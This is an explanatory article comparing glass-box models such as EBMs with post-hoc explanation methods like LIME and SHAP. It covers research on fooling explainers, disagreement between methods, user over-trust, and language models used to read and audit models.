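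### Models built to deceive

Setting inputs independently can create cases that never occur, such as a = 1 with b = 0 in the example above. A dishonest developer can exploit these cases to hide a model's bias. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a detector to recognize the artificial cases that the two methods generate. They then built models that made discriminatory predictions on real cases and harmless ones whenever the detector found an artificial case. The team, which included LIME co-inventor Sameer Singh, presented the paper six months before the tutorial.

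They tested the idea on records of criminal defendants, American communities and German loan applicants. The underlying model used only race for the first two datasets and only gender for the loans. LIME ranked a harmless input first, instead of the sensitive one, for every held-out case in the first two datasets and for 91% of the loans. SHAP was harder to fool. With one harmless input as a decoy, the trick worked on 84% of defendants, 100% of communities and 85% of loans. With two decoys, it worked on only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities, because SHAP values have to add up to a fixed total and so tend to spread credit over several inputs.

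Disguising the bias also changed some decisions, and the models built to fool SHAP agreed with the openly biased model on only 75% to 91% of held-out cases. The attack also requires a developer who sets out to deceive, so it is little evidence of how often SHAP misleads people about models built in good faith. It is still a serious problem for regulators who can only query a company's model, because they can't treat a LIME or SHAP report that shows no bias as proof that the model is fair.

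### When explanations disagree

Explanation methods can also disagree about models that weren't designed to fool them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the inputs. The comparison used two tables, a collection of news articles and a set of images.

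On the news articles, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words in the same position, but on images, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top patches. In 86% of the responses to a follow-up study, people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. On the defendants' records, the gradient methods fell into two groups, with agreement within each group but not between them. The simplest method in one group uses the gradient alone, which for a linear model is the coefficient. The simplest in the other multiplies the gradient by the input's value. These measure different things, so treating both as rankings of importance repeats the notebook's error about units.

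*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as one of several ways to debug and check a model, and proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. That would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and still both be wrong.

### Limits that better software cannot remove

Some problems remain even when the software computes everything correctly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are strongly related, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to each trained model, stable when the developer retrains, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. The core of the proof is that when two inputs, such as income and debt ratio, carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and another an equally accurate model that relies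 more on debt ratio. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to change between them. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which cuts reversals below 1% but leaves interchangeable inputs tied. They say SHAP correctly describes each model it is given, so the result is not a criticism of it. The result isn't an argument for glass-box models either, because the lasso, a linear regression that drops many inputs, is easy to read but by their calculations shows the most extreme imbalance between related inputs.

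SHAP's explanations can vary even without retraining. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces some of the differences to the random sampling of input combinations and to the background cases that fill in absent inputs. A developer can reduce the variation from sampling by drawing more samples, but has to choose which background cases to compare with.

Another criticism concerns the Shapley values themselves. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models in which an input that matters to the prediction gets a SHAP value of exactly zero. This can happen even with two inputs, a and b. Suppose a model outputs 3 when both are 0, 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally likely. When a = b = 1, the prediction is 1, which is also the average output. Learning a before b lowers the expected output by 0.5, and learning it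 after b raises it by 0.5, so its SHAP value, the average of these two changes, is zero. The same is true of b, although changing either input alone would change the output from 1 to 0.

Zero is the correct SHAP value here, because SHAP divides up the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, and in this case there is no difference. But many users will read a zero as "this input doesn't matter". The constructed models also don't show how often such cancellation occurs in practice.

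Moshkovitz and colleagues blame these disputes partly on researchers who invent methods before deciding what an explanation is for. They used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method, but only 11% as formally defining a goal for explanations and 11% as including a user study. Its answers matched the team's on 88% of a small sample, so these percentages are approximate.

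The paper also considers the argument for continuing current practice: imperfect methods give developers useful insights now, while theory may take years. Its survey of 34 researchers and practitioners offers some support for this. About 76% said explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly, though people who found the methods useful may have been more likely to respond. However, 44% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and nearly a quarter had either not tested whether their explanations matched the model or had assumed that they did.

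## When did the presenters advise using each approach, and do users understand the results?

The clearest surviving rule for choosing between the two approaches is on slides that Caruana used in December 2020, four months after the tutorial. Caruana wrote that people must use post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP if they lack the training data, were given a finished model, need a particular kind of black box for the job, or are trying to understand a complex pipeline from beginning to end. For example, a lender might use one program to read payslips, another to score the applicant and a third to set the interest rate. Even if the scoring program is a glass-box model, reading it won't fully explain the rate.

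Caruana advised people who have the data and train the model themselves to use a glass-box method such as the EBM, especially if they will also have to debug the model or make it more accurate. His main reason was that an EBM's curves are exact, while post-hoc explanations are approximate. He added that better understanding speeds up debugging and development, and that developers can edit a glass-box model to correct errors and bias. With SHAP, a developer might discover that a boosted-tree model treats asthma as protective, but the model has no single asthma term to change, so the developer would have to alter the data, retrain and check again.

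This is Caruana's advice, and the five presenters may have jointly recommended something different at KDD. Caruana didn't say who decides whether a black box is required, so a team that simply prefers neural networks could decide that it needs one. In slides from May 2022, he told developers to compare the EBM's accuracy with that of neural networks, boosted trees and random forests. This comparison makes the decision less arbitrary, but he didn't say how much extra accuracy would justify a black box.

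### A hospital and an auditor

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which pneumonia patients need intensive care. If it has its own records and data scientists, it would use an EBM under this rule. The data scientists could go through the curves with doctors and change any that look wrong before anyone uses the model. If the hospital buys a finished model from a vendor, it would use post-hoc explanation, although the danger to patients is the same. The rule doesn't cover whether the hospital should buy that model.

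Suppose a regulator sends an auditor to examine a lender's model, and the lender only lets the auditor submit applications and see the scores. The auditor has to use post-hoc methods, such as submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. The auditor could also train an EBM to imitate the lender's scores. The EBM's curves would describe the imitation exactly but the lender's model only approximately, so this would also be a post-hoc explanation.

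Liu and Yang (2026) found in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* that an auditor can learn a lot about a model just by querying it. They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial, using logistic regression, EBMs, boosted trees and neural networks. They then made 24 flawed copies, each with one planted error: too low a risk for some group of patients, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in risk with no medical basis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, seeing only their predictions. It found the planted error in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models, and listed it first in 68 of those. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect.

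It also reported many lesser problems. Of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed their preset test. Most of those described real but small features of the model, but 15% of all 1,089 described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. The audit was also easier than a real one, because the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. A simple script written by the researchers, who knew what they had planted, found all 24 flaws. And none of the models was built to hide anything, unlike the ones that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME and SHAP.

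### Data scientists trusted the graphs too readily

Caruana's reasons for preferring glass-box models depend on people understanding the graphs and acting on what they see. Several of the presenters already had evidence that people often don't. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested how data scientists use InterpretML's GAMs and the SHAP package. Jenkins and Caruana were also co-authors, with Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft, and Lundberg gave feedback. The paper appeared at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, four months before the tutorial.

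The team first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into 1994 census data. The models used this data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. For example, the team replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made predicted income spike at 38. This is the same kind of flaw that the EBM exposed in the intensive-care data.

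Eleven data scientists at a large technology company each received the data, a trained model, a printed tutorial and one of the tools. Six used a GAM, and five used SHAP with a boosted-tree model of almost the same accuracy. The researchers asked questions aimed at each problem and gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further.

| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
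|---|---|
| The 1994 data may not fit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages had been filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
| Two inputs for education held the same information | 3 of 11 |
| The categories for working hours were arbitrary | 3 of 11 |
| Three labels for federal employees meant the same thing | 1 of 11 |

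On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. One participant who used a GAM saw the spike at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another trusted SHAP partly because it was publicly available. The researchers call such over-reliance "misuse." Two others largely stopped relying on the tool because it didn't explain enough.

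The team then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data, models and tools. They assigned each person at random to GAMs or SHAP, and to normal or manipulated graphs. In the manipulated graphs, they rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important. This gave four groups of 46 to 51 people.

People who used GAMs answered more factual questions about the graphs correctly than people who used SHAP. They also felt more confident that they understood the graphs, found the work less demanding, and were more likely to doubt the model when its graphs were manipulated. These results favour glass-box models, but the survey compared two complete packages, so part of the difference may come from the design of the graphs rather than from the exactness of the explanations.

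But participants' ratings of whether the model was ready to deploy did not differ significantly between GAMs and SHAP, or between normal and nonsensical graphs. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards deployment, while 18.3% gave a low rating and 14.2% were neutral. Only 5.6% accurately described the score axis on graphs of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for the curves of individual inputs. About half did not understand these axes at all, and many thought the scores were the model's predictions.

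Participants with more machine-learning experience read the graphs more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, but some of them relied on intuition and saw nothing wrong with manipulated graphs. Participants saw prepared results and could not explore the data themselves, so the survey may understate what a careful team would find with more time.

The problem affects both approaches because users can misread even an exact explanation. A GAM curve with a spike at 38 accurately shows what the model learned, but what it learned was a data error. Someone who reads the curve as a fact about income makes the same mistake as someone who reads a SHAP plot that way.

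### Newer studies of people and explanations

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) also found that the more people understood graphs explaining a biased model, the less they trusted the model. It compared six kinds of post-hoc graph, including LIME and two SHAP designs. Average trust ranged from 45.8 for the SHAP force plot to 58.3 for graphs that show how a prediction changes as one input varies. People also perceived the most bias with the force plot and the least with the graphs that produced the most trust. A designer who judges an explanation by how much trust it creates could therefore choose the one that hides bias best. The study did not compare these graphs with a glass-box model, so it supports the warning about over-trust but does not test the advantage that Kaur and colleagues found for GAMs.

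Adding detail may make matters worse. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports an online experiment in which 83 people, in three groups, saw different amounts of impressive but distracting information about a biased model. The researchers concluded that such information can lead people to support a model without good reason. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had fewer than 30 people.

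People affected by a decision may need different explanations than developers do. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts what explanations should provide under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Some found SHAP plots confusing, and two thought the plots might be misleading. But participants also saw some value in the plots for customers who want to contest a decision, because a plot can show them what to ask about even if they don't fully understand it.

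### How Caruana's emphasis changed

In 2022, Caruana and Nori taught another KDD tutorial, InterpretML's *Why Data Scientists Prefer Glassbox Machine Learning*. Its title shows a preference for glass-box models. The outline allots 30 minutes to these models, including a comparison with black-box explanations, and 60 minutes to case studies, which cover missing values and bias. These are followed by 15 minutes on the software, 45 on privacy and 15 on editing models. Post-hoc explanation, one of the two main subjects in 2020, was now a single item in the introduction.

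Caruana and Nori thought editing could help with models trained using differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding random noise during training so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. The noise can also distort the model's curves. In the May 2022 slides, Caruana gave the example of a curve that makes age 80 look less risky than 77 or 82. A developer can see the dip and smooth it out, but the same distortion would be hard to find in a black-box model. Smaller groups need more noise to protect them, so the distortion is likely to affect minorities most.

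Caruana's claim about accuracy also became stronger, though it covered fewer kinds of data. In 2020 he said that the trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility was often untrue, and in May 2022 he said that it was no longer true for tabular data. He also told people in healthcare not to use linear or logistic regression because "they're not accurate and they lie!" That goes further than his own pneumonia results, in which logistic regression performed nearly as well as the GA2M.

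His 2022 advice also addressed some of the problems in the Kaur study. He told developers to start with all available inputs, give missing values their own codes, and investigate odd curves with subject experts. He also recommended comparing the curves with those from other years or other datasets. A jump that comes from one hospital's records may not appear in the other curves, but an error common to all the datasets will.

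The outline lists only Caruana and Nori as tutors, so it isn't evidence that Lundberg or Ribeiro had come to prefer glass-box models. The cautionary 2021 paper that Lundberg wrote with them isn't evidence of that either, since someone can agree with it and still use SHAP.

### Language models that read EBM graphs

Caruana later worked on using large language models to interpret the graphs. *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues, including Nori and Caruana, 2023) introduced TalkToEBM, a free program that converts each curve into a list of ranges and values. It then has a language model describe the curves one at a time and combine its notes into a summary of the whole glass-box model and a ranked list of surprises.

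With the pneumonia model, GPT-4 pointed out that some patients had negative albumin levels, which are impossible, and that risk fell at very high levels of creatinine, although high creatinine usually indicates worse health. It suggested that there might be too few such patients, or that doctors had treated them more aggressively, as they had patients with asthma. But some of its remarks were ambiguous. For example, a comment about risk rising with albumin could refer to any of three features of the curve, one of which was caused by missing values recorded as zero.

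Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, tested GPT-4's basic graph-reading skills. It read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs. It recognized 11 of the 12 curves that only rose or only fell, but wrongly put 9 of 50 others in that group. To check that GPT-4 wasn't just repeating prior knowledge, the researchers swapped the effects of being male and female in a model of who survived the Titanic. GPT-4 described the altered graph correctly and called the result counterintuitive.

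The same paper said it was unclear how to give a language model equal access to a black box. Liu and Yang's audits suggest that queries can now provide much of that access. GPT-6 Astra wrote formulas to imitate each model, which reproduced 99.0% of the variation in the EBMs' scores, 97.7% for boosted trees and 94.1% for neural networks. However, the formulas had a median of 128 terms, too many for a doctor to take in at a glance.

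Language models can also report too many surprises. In Liu and Yang's study, GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 22.5 problems per audit for EBMs but 1.5 for logistic regression, because an EBM's curves consist of many small steps. It also found 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered models. Only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A language model might detect the spike at age 38 that most of Kaur's participants missed, but someone still has to check its other findings against the audited model and new data.

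Caruana was still promoting this combination in 2025. The show notes for a podcast interview by Arsentyev (2025), in *Explainable Medical AI*, list a discussion of EBMs and language models in medicine and a section on the start-up Intelligible.ai. Ben Lengerich, the lead developer of the 2023 method, is the company's founder and chief executive. The notes don't specify Caruana's role in the company. Intelligible describes its product as infrastructure that helps AI systems work with structured data, and Lengerich (2026) offered a demonstration of how interpretable components derived from a dataset can reduce a language model's errors. In this use, the glass-box model provides information to another AI system as well as to people.

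### Rudin's stricter case and the defence of post-hoc methods

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is stricter than Caruana. According to Kaur and colleagues, she argued in 2019 against using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes models because the explanations may not faithfully represent what the models do. Under Caruana's rule, the hospital that buys a black box should explain it, but Rudin would question using it at all if a readable model could do the job.

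Rudin and her collaborators have proved that simple models can match complex ones under broad conditions when the data are noisy, as she explains in AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026). For example, two loan applicants may have identical records, but one loses a job and defaults while the other repays. No model, however complex, can tell them apart using those records. When there is a lot of this noise, many different models predict about equally well, and the data can't show which is best. Rudin calls this collection of models the Rashomon set. If it is large, it often includes a simple model.

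This argument gives developers a reason to look for a readable model first, but it doesn't guarantee that every problem has one. It is weakest where noise is low and complicated patterns are clear, as in many image tasks. Rudin is more ambitious here than Caruana, who has said that GA2Ms do not suit raw pixels. According to Quanta Magazine (2023), Rudin's team set out to show that neural networks for medical images can also become glass boxes.

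Rudin considers black boxes generally fine for advertising, where mistakes matter less, and for outlining organs on a scan if a person can correct the result. Rudin also says that nobody yet knows what interpretability would mean for large language models. Caruana may be moving closer to Rudin's position on tabular data in medicine. In an interview with Sylvia in *Opening the “Black Box”*, he said people were asking whether policy should require glass-box models for such data. He called the growing awareness very important but did not explicitly endorse a requirement.

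The main argument for post-hoc methods, which Moshkovitz and colleagues considered, is that imperfect explanations are already useful in practice, as LIME's were in the husky experiment. This answers the claim that post-hoc explanations are useless, but not Rudin's objection to relying on them in high-stakes decisions, because a method can expose a serious fault without being good enough to show that a model has none.
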